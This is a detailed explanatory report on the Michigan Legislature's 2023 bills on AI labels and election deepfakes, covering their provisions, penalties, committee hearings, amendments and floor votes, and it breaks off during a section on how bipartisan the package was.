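# The Michigan Legislature's 2023 debate over Penelope Tsernoglou's election deepfake bills

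## What did the five bills propose, and why were they introduced in October 2023?

On October 12, 2023, four members of the Michigan House of Representatives introduced five bills, House Bills 5141 to 5145, on artificial intelligence in elections. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat from East Lansing who chaired the House Elections Committee, led the package and sponsored its two main bills. House Bill 5141 required a label on political advertising made with AI, and House Bill 5144 restricted deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with software so that a person convincingly appears to say or do something they did not. Four of the five bills passed both chambers within a month and became law.

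Matthew Bierlein, a Republican from Vassar, sponsored House Bill 5143. Two Democrats, Ranjeev Puri of Canton and Noah Arbit of West Bloomfield, sponsored House Bills 5142 and 5145. Michigan House Democrats (2023) called the package bipartisan in their announcement, which was accurate but a little generous, since only a handful of the 35 names on House Bill 5144 were Republican. Republican support was still useful because the Democratic majorities were narrow. Democrats had won both chambers in 2022 for the first time in nearly 40 years, but Safe & Just Michigan's *Election Brings Change to Lansing* (2022) put their margins at just 56 to 54 in the House and 20 to 18 in the Senate. If one House Democrat defected, a bill would fall short unless a Republican voted for it.

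### House Bill 5141: a label for AI-made election material

Michigan's campaign finance law already required campaigns to disclose who had paid for an advertisement. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5141* (2023) added a disclosure about how the ad was made. Its main term, "qualified political advertisement", meant an ad about a candidate, an election or a ballot question that contained any image, audio or video generated wholly or partly by AI. The ad also had to come from a candidate, a committee or someone acting for them. A committee is the legal entity through which campaigns and political groups raise and spend money.

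The bill required anyone who created, published or first distributed such an ad to state in it that AI had generated all or part of it. In a text or graphic ad, the statement had to be at least as large as most of the other text, and in an audio ad it had to last at least three seconds. A video with sound needed both a spoken statement and a written one that stayed on screen for at least four seconds.

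The bill also applied well beyond campaigns. It required anyone who created, published or distributed other AI-generated material mentioning an election, a candidate or a ballot question to attach a fixed disclaimer. This requirement covered text as well as pictures and sound, and it applied year-round. Read literally, a resident who asked a chatbot to draft a post about a local tax proposal and left the disclaimer off would have violated it. Recorded phone calls urging people to vote a certain way also needed a disclaimer if AI had produced any part of them.

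As worded, the new labeling section applied whether or not the material deceived anybody and whether or not the person responsible knew that AI had made it. The bill exempted broadcasters that ran political ads for payment, and news programs and publications that disclosed that the material was fake. It also exempted satire and parody, but only in qualified political advertisements, so a private citizen's AI-made joke about a candidate still needed the disclaimer.

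### House Bill 5144: a ban on deceptive media before elections

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144* (2023) instead amended the state's election law to restrict "materially deceptive media", meaning an image, audio or video that meets three conditions. It falsely shows a person, whom the bill calls the "depicted individual", in speech, conduct or an appearance that never happened. A reasonable viewer or listener would wrongly believe it. Its maker relied substantially on technical means rather than on another person's skill at impersonation, which rules out a comedian's impression. The bill never mentions artificial intelligence, so a convincing Photoshop edit could qualify.

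Making such media was no offense under the bill. Distributing it, or agreeing with someone else to distribute it, was an offense when four conditions held together:

- The person knew that the media falsely represented the depicted individual, or recklessly disregarded whether it did.
- The distribution took place within 90 days before an election.
- The person meant to damage a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, and such damage was reasonably likely.
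- The person meant to change how people voted by fooling them into thinking the depicted events were real, and this too was reasonably likely.

Under each of the last two conditions, a prosecutor would have to prove both what the sender intended and what the clip was likely to do. The ban therefore excludes a crude fake that no one would believe, however malicious the sender. It also excludes a convincing fake forwarded by someone who believes it is genuine, unless they were reckless about it. The third condition is limited to candidates, so House Bill 5144 would not cover a deepfake aimed purely at a ballot question, although the labeling bill covered ballot questions.

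Even when all four conditions held, the ban did not apply if the media carried a disclaimer. The disclaimer had to state that the media had been manipulated by technical means and that the speech or conduct shown did not occur. On a video, it had to stay visible throughout.

### The supporting bills and the penalties

The remaining three bills were short. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5143* (2023) defined artificial intelligence for the labeling bill as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by humans, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". House Bill 5142 added a third or later labeling offense to the state's sentencing guidelines as a Class G felony, and House Bill 5145 added repeat deepfake offenses as a Class E felony.

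Tie-bars, clauses that keep one bill from taking effect unless another named bill also becomes law, linked some of the bills to each other. House Bills 5141 and 5143 each depended on the other, House Bill 5142 depended on 5141, and House Bill 5145 depended on 5144. No tie-bar connected the labeling bills with the deepfake bills, so legislators could enact either group without the other.

These were the maximum penalties as introduced. Where the table lists a fine with a jail or prison term, a court could impose either or both.

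| Offense | First violation | Later violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified political advertisement without a label (HB 5141) | Misdemeanor: 93 days, $1,000 | Second: misdemeanor, 93 days, $1,500. Third and later: felony, 2 years, $2,000 |
| Other AI-generated election communication without a disclaimer, by anyone except a committee (HB 5141) | Civil infraction: $250 | Misdemeanor: 93 days, $1,000 |
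| The same, by a committee (HB 5141) | Misdemeanor: 93 days, $1,000 | Misdemeanor: 93 days, $1,000 |
| Materially deceptive media without a disclaimer (HB 5144) | Misdemeanor: 90 days, $500 | Within five years of a conviction: felony, 5 years, $1,000 |

The penalties were slightly odd in that, on a first offense, a campaign that forgot to label a harmless AI-generated image risked a larger fine than a person who knowingly spread a deepfake to swing an election. Each unlabeled ad also counted as a separate violation, so a campaign running several could in principle reach the felony tier quickly. Repeat offenders who distributed deepfakes faced a much heavier penalty, up to five years in prison. Both bills also let the attorney general and injured candidates ask a court for an injunction ordering the violator to stop.

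Consider a truthful campaign ad whose only AI-generated element is a picture of a downtown street behind the candidate. House Bill 5141 would require a label because one partly AI-generated image is enough, but House Bill 5144 would not cover the ad because nobody in it appears to do anything they did not do.

If a rival campaign used AI to fake a recording of the candidate promising to close the local hospital, and released it three weeks before the vote, House Bills 5141 and 5144 might both apply. A label that satisfied one bill would not satisfy the other. Under House Bill 5141, a three-second statement at the start or the end that AI generated the ad would be enough. House Bill 5144 required a disclaimer at both the start and the end, making clear that the candidate never spoke those words.

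### Why the sponsors acted in 2023

The main reason the sponsors gave was the approaching presidential election. In their announcement, they cited a warning from the Brennan Center (a law and policy institute) and others that 2024 would be the first national campaign in which ordinary users could synthesize anyone's voice or produce photorealistic images of people doing almost anything. Tsernoglou said labels would keep fake or altered content from misleading voters. Bierlein stressed transparency, and Puri called regulation and disclaimers "long overdue".

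A few real cases gave the argument some support. In June 2023, the presidential campaign of Florida Governor Ron DeSantis shared a video attacking Donald Trump, then his rival for the Republican nomination. It included three pictures of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a leading federal health official during the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023) reported that the pictures appeared to be AI-generated, and Morris (2023) reported in Fortune that media forensics experts had reached the same view. The pictures are close to a textbook case for House Bill 5144 because they showed a real person in a false event that viewers were likely to believe.

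The next month Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting DeSantis, ran a television ad in Iowa in which an imitation of Trump's voice criticized the state's Republican governor, Kim Reynolds. (A super PAC is a political group that may raise unlimited money if it does not coordinate with a candidate.) CBS News' *Super PAC supporting DeSantis targets Trump in Iowa* described the voice as AI-generated. Poynter (2023) pointed out that the words matched what Trump had written on the social network Truth Social, but he had never said them aloud, so the ad would mislead listeners about his speech but not his opinion. Whether House Bill 5144 would have covered such an ad in a Michigan race depends on how a court read "falsely depicts".

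The Republican National Committee had used AI differently in April, in a video responding to President Joe Biden's campaign launch. The video showed an imagined second Biden term with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, failing banks and cities full of crime. According to Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023), the committee disclosed in advance that AI had generated it. Imagined scenes of this kind fall under the labeling bill.

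None of these examples came from a Michigan race, and Bridge Michigan, a state news site, called the use of AI in political content rare. The case for the bills therefore rested mostly on a prediction that, with the tools cheap and improving, rules would come too late if legislators waited for a damaging fake. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it gave legislators little evidence about how often deepfakes would appear or how many votes they might change.

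Other states had already moved. Arbit said the package would make Michigan "the national leader" in protecting elections from AI-powered disinformation, but Public Citizen's *Michigan Introduces Legislation to Regulate A.I. in Elections* listed four states with earlier legislation. The House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023), an analysis by the nonpartisan staff who explain bills to House members, described what each had done:

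- Texas in 2019 banned creating and distributing deepfakes intended to influence an election in the 30 days before it.
- California passed a law the same year with a 60-day window. The agency noted that it was in effect only until January 1, 2023, which would leave three state laws in force when Tsernoglou's bills appeared.
- Minnesota in 2023 regulated deepfakes distributed within 90 days of an election, the same window as House Bill 5144.
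- Washington in 2023 required campaigns to disclose deepfakes in their communications.

When the bills were introduced, it was unclear whether federal election rules covered deepfakes. Federal law forbids federal candidates and their agents to fraudulently misrepresent themselves as speaking for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that a deepfake does this by making the opponent appear to say things they never said, and it wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to write that reading into its rules. The commission split 3 to 3 on a first request in June 2023. Some commissioners doubted their authority, and others objected that the request did not name the regulation it sought to change. Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023), filed on July 13, tried to answer both points. Inside Political Law's *FEC Seeks Comment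 on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock* (2023) reported that the commissioners voted unanimously this time to publish the petition for comment. The comment period closed on October 16, four days after the Michigan bills were introduced.

The House Fiscal Agency told legislators that the Federal Election Commission (FEC) had "begun the process for a proposed rule", but the commission had only asked the public whether it should begin. It later decided against a rule, and the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) announced that existing law already applied to any technology and that the commission would take cases one by one. Even if the commission had adopted a rule, it would have covered only federal candidates and their agents, leaving races for governor, the Legislature and local office to the states.

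### From committee to signature

A House bill goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing. Tsernoglou chaired the committee that first considered the package. As the Michigan Legislature's *A Student's Guide to the Legislative Process in Michigan* (2023) explains, the committee may do nothing or send the bill to the full House with or without changes. A full replacement text is called a substitute, and is labeled H-1 or H-2 for House versions and S-1 for a Senate version. A chamber "passes" a bill by approving it, but a committee member who "passes" on a bill declines to vote yes or no.

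On the House floor, members consider amendments at second reading and take a recorded vote at third reading. The bill needs a majority of all members elected and serving, or 56 votes in a full House of 110. The Senate then repeats the process. If senators change the bill, the House votes on whether to accept the changes, which is called concurrence, or the chambers negotiate. The governor, who in 2023 was Democrat Gretchen Whitmer, has 14 days to sign or veto the final text. The state constitution also requires each chamber to hold a bill for at least five days before passing it (Yuille, 2023, *Constitutional Requirements for Bills and Laws*). The two chambers could therefore finish in under two weeks if their leaders wished.

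Bridge Michigan reported that Tsernoglou thought the Legislature had about two months to finish if the rules were to cover the 2024 campaign season. The rules on effective dates probably explain this deadline. A new law normally takes effect 90 days after the end of the year's session, unless two-thirds of the members of each chamber vote to give it immediate effect. That takes 74 votes in a full House and 26 in a full Senate, far more than the Democrats had. Without those votes, a law passed in 2023 would still take effect well before November 2024, but one passed in 2024 would normally not take effect until 2025.

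The Democrats also risked losing their House majority because two of their members were running for mayor. When both won in November, Bridge Michigan reported that their departures would leave the House tied at 54 to 54. This risk gave the party a second reason to move its bills that autumn, though the sponsors did not mention it in their announcement.

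## What did supporters and doubters say in committee?

The House Elections Committee dealt with the package in one meeting on October 17, 2023, five days after the sponsors introduced it. Three organizations testified in favor, and nobody testified against it. Four committee members, two Democrats and two Republicans, raised doubts, more about penalties, proof and haste than about the idea of regulating deepfakes.

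### The demonstrations and the case for the bills

Tsernoglou played her colleagues a recording in which President Biden seemed to praise her bills with the words "no more malarky", then told them it was fake. Bridge Michigan reported that a friend had made it with an AI tool in about three minutes. Bierlein and Arbit helped her present more examples, according to News From The States' *Lawmakers push forward on package addressing deepfakes in political ads* (2023), which wrongly puts the meeting on a Monday.

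Voters Not Politicians, a nonpartisan Michigan group that campaigns for election reform and open government, released its own deepfake just before the hearing. According to the group's *MI's Leading Voting Rights Org Releases Deepfake Ad*, the video showed three former governors endorsing things they opposed. Rick Snyder spoke up for collective bargaining, John Engler wanted higher taxes, and Jennifer Granholm called green energy "a fad". All three also cheered for Ohio State's football team, the University of Michigan's rival. Kim Murphy-Kovalick, the group's programs director, said the aim was "to shock lawmakers and the public" with what the technology could already do.

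Both fakes showed how cheap and quick the tools had become. They were weaker evidence that deepfakes would fool voters, since Tsernoglou explained her clip right after playing it and nobody tested it on people who hadn't heard the explanation. Neither fake would clearly have violated House Bill 5144, because the Biden clip damaged no candidate and the video was about governors who had left office.

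Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, supported the bills. He granted that deepfakes "are not yet prevalent in American politics" but thought it "a near certainty" that they would be unless legislators stepped in. In a statement that Common Dreams (2023) carried when the sponsors introduced the bills, he had warned more broadly that voters would become unable to tell authentic media from fakes. That would hurt even people who are never deceived by a deepfake, because they could no longer rely on genuine recordings. A labeling rule can only partly address this problem, since the people most determined to deceive are the least likely to attach a label.

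Public Citizen was also pressing for a federal rule at the time. When the House later passed the package, Public Citizen's *Michigan House Passes Bipartisan Bills to Regulate A.I. in Elections* quoted Weissman praising lawmakers for "setting an example for the rest of the nation".

Erin Schor, legislative policy director at the Michigan Department of State, which oversees elections, argued more modestly that the bills fitted the state's tradition of "making sure that voters are making informed decisions". Michigan already requires "paid for by" statements on political material and gives voters a 100-word summary of each ballot question. The comparison works well for House Bill 5141, which would add one more line of disclosure to an ad, but less well for House Bill 5144, under which a second deepfake within five years could send someone to prison.

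Bierlein, who co-sponsored the package but did not sit on the committee, told members that without a clear framework now, "we're going to be playing catch up later". The House Fiscal Agency summed up the supporters' position as a call for "initial guardrails", with disclaimers that would inform voters without restricting free speech.

The agency recorded one opponent, Pure Integrity for Michigan Elections. News From The States identified its representative as Sheri Ritchie, who did not speak, and reported that she also represented Michigan Fair Elections, Stand Up Michigan and the Freedom Alliance Project. Neither account gives her reasons, so any explanation, such as a free-speech objection, would be a guess based on the groups' backgrounds. Michigan Fair Elections, which shares a blog with Pure Integrity, was set up by Republican activists, lawyers and officials who falsely call the 2020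 election fraudulent. Stand Up Michigan grew out of resistance to Governor Whitmer's Covid-19 orders and says its cause includes constitutional freedoms.

### Doubts among the committee's members

Jamie Churches, a Democrat from Wyandotte and a former teacher, worried that young people "may not understand the gravity of this". She said they might be too intent on going viral to think about the political or criminal consequences. Dylan Wegela, a Democrat from Garden City, wanted the bills to treat "uncle Bob creating their own deep fake" differently from political operatives who set out to mislead voters.

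The package already made part of that distinction. A resident who left the label off AI-made election material would at first face only a small fine, which Tsernoglou described as a warning. But a second violation could bring jail time, and a careless person could easily commit two. House Bill 5144 set the same penalties for amateurs and professionals, but it required intent, so a teenager who faked a candidate's voice purely to get views, not to change anyone's vote, would not violate it. The two Democrats' worry therefore applied more to the labeling bill, which covered people whatever their motive.

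According to Michigan Public's *House Elections Committee advances AI election bills*, the sponsors said they wanted to punish people who create and distribute fakes, not people who unknowingly share them on social media. House Bill 5144 matched that aim by requiring knowledge or recklessness, but House Bill 5141 did not, since its rule for ordinary residents covered anyone who distributed unlabeled AI material about an election. Davidson (2023), in *Poll worker protections, AI rules for political ads bills passed*, reported that the final text dropped the penalties for people outside campaigns. On labels, at least, Wegela therefore got the distinction he wanted.

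Jay DeBoyer, a Republican from Clay Township, said he was not against the legislation and saw value in it. But he worried about how anyone would prove that content was fake, and that a candidate might use an injunction to take down something damaging but true. By the time the courts had sorted it out, he said, "the election's over". House Bill 5144 allowed sanctions for frivolous complaints, but DeBoyer said circuit courts often did not impose them.

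Tsernoglou answered that the attorney general or the candidate would still have to prove the fakery with witnesses and evidence, as in any other case. The House Fiscal Agency's summary of House Bill 5144 partly supports her, since a plaintiff seeking an injunction needed clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that the defendant knew the media was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. But DeBoyer was worried about what would happen before a case was decided. The version of the bill that reached the Senate addressed this more directly by ruling out preliminary injunctions, which courts issue before deciding a case. However, that also meant an actual deepfake could stay up in the meantime.

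Tsernoglou also told reporters that the package could cover pictures like the DeSantis campaign's fakes of Trump and Fauci if Michigan viewers could see them on social media within 90 days of an election. People in Michigan can see almost anything posted publicly, so on her reading an out-of-state campaign would have to consider Michigan's rules whenever it used a deepfake online.

Rachelle Smit, a Republican from Martin and the committee's minority vice chair, mainly wanted more time. She thought there were "a lot of things that could be fleshed out still" and hoped to hear more from experts. Tsernoglou said she was "open to improvements" and invited members to draft amendments before the floor vote, but she would not delay the bills, because she wanted the rules in place before any election in 2024. The sponsors themselves told the committee that the bills still needed work. This tends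 to support Smit's description but does not settle whether the committee should have waited.

The committee then sent the bills to the full House by 6 votes to 0. All six Democrats voted yes, including Churches and Wegela, while Republicans Smit and DeBoyer passed instead of voting yes or no. (Michigan Public reported that both Republicans "approved", apparently a slip for "passed".) Murphy-Kovalick had predicted strong bipartisan support, but no Republican voted for the bills at this first vote. Passing left Smit and DeBoyer free to support an amended version, but Davidson reported that Smit argued on the House floor two weeks later that the bills were ripe for abuse and unconstitutional.

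### One afternoon in the Senate committee

The House passed the package on November 1 and sent it to the Senate Committee on Elections and Ethics, chaired by Democrat Jeremy Moss. The committee met at 1 p.m. on Wednesday, November 8, the day before the Legislature's last voting session of the year.

Tsernoglou again stressed timing, telling senators that the bills had to be in effect by the 2024 election, according to The Livingston Post's *AI use disclaimers for election ads passes in Senate*. Otherwise, she said, voters could be fooled by entirely computer-generated images that were extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to spot.

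Senate staff reported a little more of the testimony, without naming witnesses, in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill 5144 (Substitute H-1 as reported without amendment)*. The testimony concerned old-fashioned editing as well as AI. Voters had long shared doctored pictures online, and the newer fear was that political leaders would make such pictures seem legitimate by using them too. The staff's example was a photograph that Paul Gosar, a member of Congress from Arizona, posted in 2020. It had been edited to show former President Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, which never happened. The example helps explain why House Bill 5144 covered any technical manipulation, not just AI. But it doesn't fit the ban well, because the ban required likely harm to a candidate and Obama was not running for office in 2020.

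No other witness can be named with confidence. The Michigan Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2023) contains the committee's attendance and votes but no list of speakers, or of the cards on which people register a position without speaking. These were the votes on November 8:

| Bill | Yes | No | Present, but not listed as voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HB 5141 (labels) | 5 | 1: Johnson | McMorrow, McBroom |
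| HB 5143 (definition of AI) | 6 | 1: Johnson | McBroom |
| HB 5144 (deepfakes) | 5 | 2: Johnson, McBroom | McMorrow |
| HB 5145 (sentencing for deepfakes) | 5 | 2: Johnson, McBroom | McMorrow |

Democrats cast all the yes votes, and Republicans cast all the no votes. Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat, voted only on House Bill 5143. The journal does not record why, but she brought amendments to the Senate floor the next day. The committee did not advance House Bill 5142, which set sentencing guidelines for a labeling felony. The committee's version of House Bill 5141 had replaced the criminal penalties with civil fines.

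*Roll Call*, a page on the bill-tracking website LegiScan, gives a different result for House Bill 5144, showing that it left committee by 11 votes to 0, with seven Democrats and four Republicans in favor. That cannot be right, since the committee had only eight members. The eleven names are exactly those of the senators who approved Senate Bill 465, a change to the vehicle code, in the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The journal prints that vote a little above the elections votes, and LegiScan seems to have attached the wrong roll call. The mistake makes a party-line vote look unanimous and lists Ed McBroom as a supporter of a bill he voted against.

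Ruth Johnson, the Republican who opposed all four bills, had been Michigan's secretary of state before Jocelyn Benson. On November 9, she said on the Senate floor that the bills were "huge changes in Michigan election law" and deserved time for testimony and feedback from the people they affected. She appreciated the intent but found the process "just too rushed".

The dates support her point about the pace. Each chamber's committee heard the bills and voted on them in one sitting, and the full Senate voted a day after its committee did. Senate staff completed their summary of House Bill 5144 on November 13, four days after that vote. They finished a companion summary of the labeling bills, the Michigan Legislature's *Campaigns; Artificial Intelligence*, the same day, so senators cannot have had the final version of either when they voted. In October Tsernoglou had spoken of about two months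 to finish the work, but the Legislature took just over three weeks. The deadline was partly the Democrats' own, since they controlled both chambers and chose when to adjourn. But neither Smit in committee nor Johnson in her statement named a clause she wanted rewritten, which made the request for more time easier to refuse.

### Benson and other election officials

Schor had spoken for the Department of State in October. Benson, the Democrat who led the department, commented on November 1 in the Michigan Secretary of State's *Secretary Benson statement on House passage of legislation to improve election security* (2023). She first welcomed bills to protect election workers, which the House had passed that day. She then praised the AI measures' "necessary disclosure requirements" and the criminal penalties for people who use AI "to intentionally deceive Michigan voters about elections". She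 hoped the Senate would agree before it adjourned, and promised to work with police and election officials to implement the measures in time for 2024. She did not mention the penalties for people who had deceived nobody, which troubled Churches and Wegela.

While the Senate committee was considering the bills on November 8, Benson was in Washington, representing the country's secretaries of state at a United States Senate forum on AI and elections. The Michigan Secretary of State's *Secretary Benson calls for federal, state laws to protect elections* (2023) set out the five challenges she raised there:

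- disinformation tailored to very small areas
- false information aimed at language-minority voters
- more harassment of election officials and poll workers
- unfair use of AI to purge voter rolls
- the need for federal money to defend state systems against cyberattacks

The Michigan bills did not cover most of what Benson described, because she was talking about threats to the running of elections and the bills mostly dealt with threats to candidates. For instance, an AI-written message giving Spanish-speaking voters the wrong election date depicts nobody, so it would not count as materially deceptive media. The House version of House Bill 5141 would have required a disclaimer on such a message, but the Senate committee's version limited that requirement to ads by candidates and committees.

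In an interview later that month for The 'Gander's *Michigan to join effort to regulate deepfake political ads* (2023), Benson said that federal law could do only so much about AI in state and local races, but that states needed federal money to hire someone "to just handle AI" and to teach voters how to spot deepfakes. "We can't do it on our own," she said. The House Fiscal Agency had estimated that the bills would have no fiscal impact on her department, so the package did not pay for the staff or voter education she wanted. When Whitmer signed a wider set of election bills at the end of November, Benson welcomed "these new tools" as a group in the Michigan Governor's Office's *Whitmer signs election bills to ensure every vote can be cast* (2023) and did not single out AI.

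No county or city clerks, who run elections locally in Michigan, appear on the House Fiscal Agency's list of those who testified or registered a position in October. The news reports on the two hearings do not quote any either.

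## How were the bills amended, and who voted for them?

Legislators changed the package in three rounds between October 31 and November 9, 2023. Most changes narrowed the bills by limiting the kinds of media they covered or requiring stronger proof, but a few made House Bill 5144 stricter. Every House Democrat voted for all five bills, and every Senate Democrat voted for the four that reached the Senate floor. Between two and seven House Republicans also voted for each bill, but no Republican senator voted for any of them.

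### The House substitutes of October 31

The House Elections Committee sent the bills to the full House unchanged, despite its members' doubts. Two weeks later, Tsernoglou offered substitutes for her own two bills on the floor. The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2023) for October 31 shows that members adopted both, H-2 for House Bill 5141 and H-1 for House Bill 5144, and moved the other three bills forward as introduced.

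The main change to House Bill 5141 raised the amount of AI-generated material an ad could contain before it needed a label. The original bill covered material that AI had generated "partially or wholly", while the substitute covered material it had generated wholly "or substantially". If a campaign used AI to remove a lamppost from a real photograph, the original wording would have required a label, but the new wording probably would not. An entirely AI-generated picture of a street would probably still need one, even if it was harmless.

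The original test was easy to apply but covered trivial edits. The new one was more sensible, though it required campaigns to judge how much AI use was too much.

H-2 also exempted publishers that had a written disclosure policy. This shifted some of the responsibility for an ad from the newspaper or website that ran it to the campaign that made it.

The substitute for House Bill 5144 changed three things:

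- **Knowledge.** H-1 dropped recklessness, so only people who knew that a clip was false could violate the ban.
- **Appearance.** H-1 removed false appearances from the definition of materially deceptive media, which left speech and conduct.
- **Lawsuits.** H-1 let organizations representing voters sue, in addition to the attorney general and injured candidates.

Dropping recklessness was probably the most important change. A party volunteer might receive a damaging clip of a rival candidate from an anonymous account, suspect that it is fake and forward it anyway. Under the original bill, a prosecutor could have argued that the volunteer was reckless. Under H-1, the prosecutor would have to prove that the volunteer knew the clip was fake. This fitted the sponsors' stated aim of not punishing people who share fakes unknowingly, but it also gave people a reason not to check whether a clip was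 real before sharing it.

Removing "appearance" from the definition had a smaller effect. A fake that only made a candidate look older or sicker might no longer be banned. The DeSantis campaign's pictures of Trump hugging Fauci would still fit the definition, because a hug is conduct.

By contrast, giving voter groups the right to sue broadened enforcement. A candidate might not want to draw more attention to a damaging fake, and the attorney general might have other priorities. A voter group could now sue when neither did, although it would still have to prove that the person responsible knew the clip was false.

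### Two Republican amendments on where to sue

On November 1, just before the final House votes, Republicans Bierlein, who sponsored House Bill 5143, and DeBoyer, who had raised doubts in committee, amended House Bills 5141 and 5144, respectively. Each amendment deleted one item from a list of courts, so plaintiffs could no longer automatically file in the Ingham County circuit court and would have to use another venue on the list.

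The attorney general's office is in Lansing, in Ingham County, so the original rule would have been convenient for the state but less so for a defendant hundreds of miles away in the Upper Peninsula. The county also leans heavily Democratic, which may have made Republicans wary of sending election disputes there. The House journal does not record either man's reasons.

The Democratic majority accepted both amendments. These were fairly easy concessions because they changed where a case could be heard but not what anyone could publish. DeBoyer voted against the bill even though his amendment was accepted.

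### The floor votes

The Michigan House journal for November 1 lists the members who voted for and against each bill. The table combines those votes with the totals from the Michigan Senate journal for November 9.

| Bill | House, November 1 | House Republicans in favor | Senate, November 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HB 5141 (labels) | 59–51 | 3: BeGole, Bierlein, Schuette | 20–16 |
| HB 5142 (sentencing for labeling offenses) | 59–51 | 3: BeGole, Bierlein, Schuette | No vote |
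| HB 5143 (definition of AI) | 63–47 | 7: BeGole, Bierlein, Bruck, DeBoer, Mueller, Schuette, Tisdel | 20–16 |
| HB 5144 (deepfakes) | 60–50 | 4: BeGole, Bierlein, Mueller, Schuette | 20–16 |
| HB 5145 (sentencing for deepfakes) | 58–52 | 2: BeGole, Bierlein | 20–16 |

(DeBoer, who supported the definition of AI, is a different member from DeBoyer, who opposed all five bills.)

All 56 House Democrats voted for every bill, including Churches and Wegela, the two who had worried in committee about penalties for young people and amateurs. A bill needed 56 votes to pass, so Republican votes did not decide any of the results. Smit and DeBoyer, the two Republicans who had declined to vote in committee, voted against every bill.

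Republican support was highest for the bill defining AI, which imposed no restrictions by itself, and lowest for the sentencing bill that accompanied the deepfake ban. This suggests that penalties put some Republicans off, but the numbers are too small to prove it. Schuette, for example, voted for the deepfake ban and against its sentencing guidelines, but supported the guidelines for labeling offenses. Mueller voted for the deepfake ban but not for the labeling bill.

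The opponents left little explanation of their votes. Members can have their reasons for voting no printed in the House journal, and three Republicans did so that day for a set of gun bills, but nobody did for the AI bills. Smit's floor speech, which Davidson reported, is the clearest account of the House opposition.

The Senate's journal contains one statement on the bills, in which Johnson complained about haste. Joseph Bellino, another Republican, formally joined her statement. Johnson said she could not support the bills "at this time", leaving open whether she would support a later version.

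### The Senate drops the labeling crimes

The Senate's elections committee made the largest change to House Bill 5141 on November 8. Its substitute, S-1, limited the labeling requirement to ads by candidates and committees, so a resident who asked a chatbot to draft a post about a local tax proposal would no longer need a disclaimer. It also replaced the criminal penalties with civil fines, which meant a campaign that repeatedly omitted the labels would not risk a felony charge.

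The committee did not send House Bill 5142 to the floor, almost certainly because S-1 left no labeling felony for it to add to the sentencing guidelines. The journal records no reason, but the same committee advanced House Bill 5145, the matching bill for deepfake offenses, which remained crimes. None of the other bills depended on House Bill 5142, so leaving it behind did not harm the rest of the package.

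The full Senate then made two more changes to House Bill 5141. One added the word "originally", apparently so that whoever first put out an ad would have to label it, but people who passed it on would not. The other exempted businesses regulated by the Michigan Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission, and their affiliates. The Public Service Commission oversees electricity, gas and some telephone companies, and the federal agency oversees broadcasting and other communications.

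McMorrow probably proposed the business exemption, since she brought amendments to the floor. The Senate made these changes in the Committee of the Whole, where all the senators consider amendments together, and the journal records only the results of that stage, not who proposed each change.

The exemption makes obvious sense for a cable or telephone company that only carries other people's ads. But it applied to everything the business did, not just its work as a carrier. Read literally, it could also exempt an electricity company that helped make an unlabeled ad about a ballot question. The journal contains no evidence that senators wanted that result.

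The Senate replaced the text of House Bill 5143 in committee and the text of House Bill 5145 on the floor. The journal lists both substitutes but not what they changed.

### The Senate limits the deepfake ban to AI

House Bill 5144 reached the Senate floor unchanged from the version the House passed, which also covered fakes made without AI. The Senate's amendments restricted the ban to media "produced by artificial intelligence", using the definition in House Bill 5143. MichiganVotes, a website that tracks state legislation, reproduces the amendments in *2023 House Bill 5144 / Public Act 265* (2023).

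This change excluded fakes made without AI. The final bill would not cover a genuine recording slowed down to make a candidate sound drunk, even though it could mislead voters. It also would not cover a picture like the one of Obama and Rouhani if someone made it with conventional photo-editing software, even during a campaign.

The narrower rule is defensible, since the sponsors had based their case on new AI tools, and doctored photographs had existed for decades without such a law. But a skilled manual edit deceives voters just as much. The amendment also meant that prosecutors would have to prove how someone had made a clip, as well as that it was false.

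The other Senate amendment tightened the disclaimer exemption. To qualify, media made by editing an existing image, audio or video would also have to cite the source of the unedited version.

If a group used AI to change one sentence in a real speech by a candidate for governor, a prominent disclaimer would no longer be enough to protect the group. It would also have to direct viewers to the original speech, which would help voters check what the candidate really said. A group that invented the entire speech with AI would not need a citation, because there would be no original to cite.

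The Senate also added a tie-bar that kept House Bill 5144, the deepfake ban, from taking effect unless House Bill 5143 became law. The ban now used that bill's definition of AI and could not work properly without it.

### Final passage in one evening

The Senate returned from a recess at 5:05 p.m. on November 9. By 5:56 p.m., it had debated adjourning for the year, amended and passed the four AI bills, and passed four others.

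Each AI bill passed by 20 votes to 16. Every Democrat voted in favor, and every Republican present voted against. Two Republicans, Ed McBroom and Jim Runestad, had left for the day with permission. McBroom had opposed House Bills 5144 and 5145 in committee, so the count probably slightly understates the opposition.

The House still had to accept the Senate's changes. Its rules normally hold an amended bill for a day, but the Michigan House journal for November 9 shows members setting that rule aside for other bills, and they must have done the same for these. That day, the House voted 61 to 45 to accept the changes to House Bill 5144. In *2023 House Bill 5143 / Public Act 264* (2023), MichiganVotes gives the same total for the bill defining AI. The House also accepted the Senate's versions of House Bills 5141 and 5145.

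Since the House had only 56 Democrats, at least five Republicans must have voted to concur on each of the two bills with a known total. This was a small gain for House Bill 5144, which four Republicans had supported eight days earlier. The limit to AI may have won over a member or two, but the totals alone don't prove it. Republican support for House Bill 5143 probably fell from seven to five, partly because Bruck, one of the seven, was absent.

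### How bipartisan was the package?

Supporters called the bills "bipartisan", which describes the drafting better than the voting. Bierlein sponsored one of the bills and promoted the package throughout, Schuette co-sponsored it, and the House adopted an amendment from an opponent.

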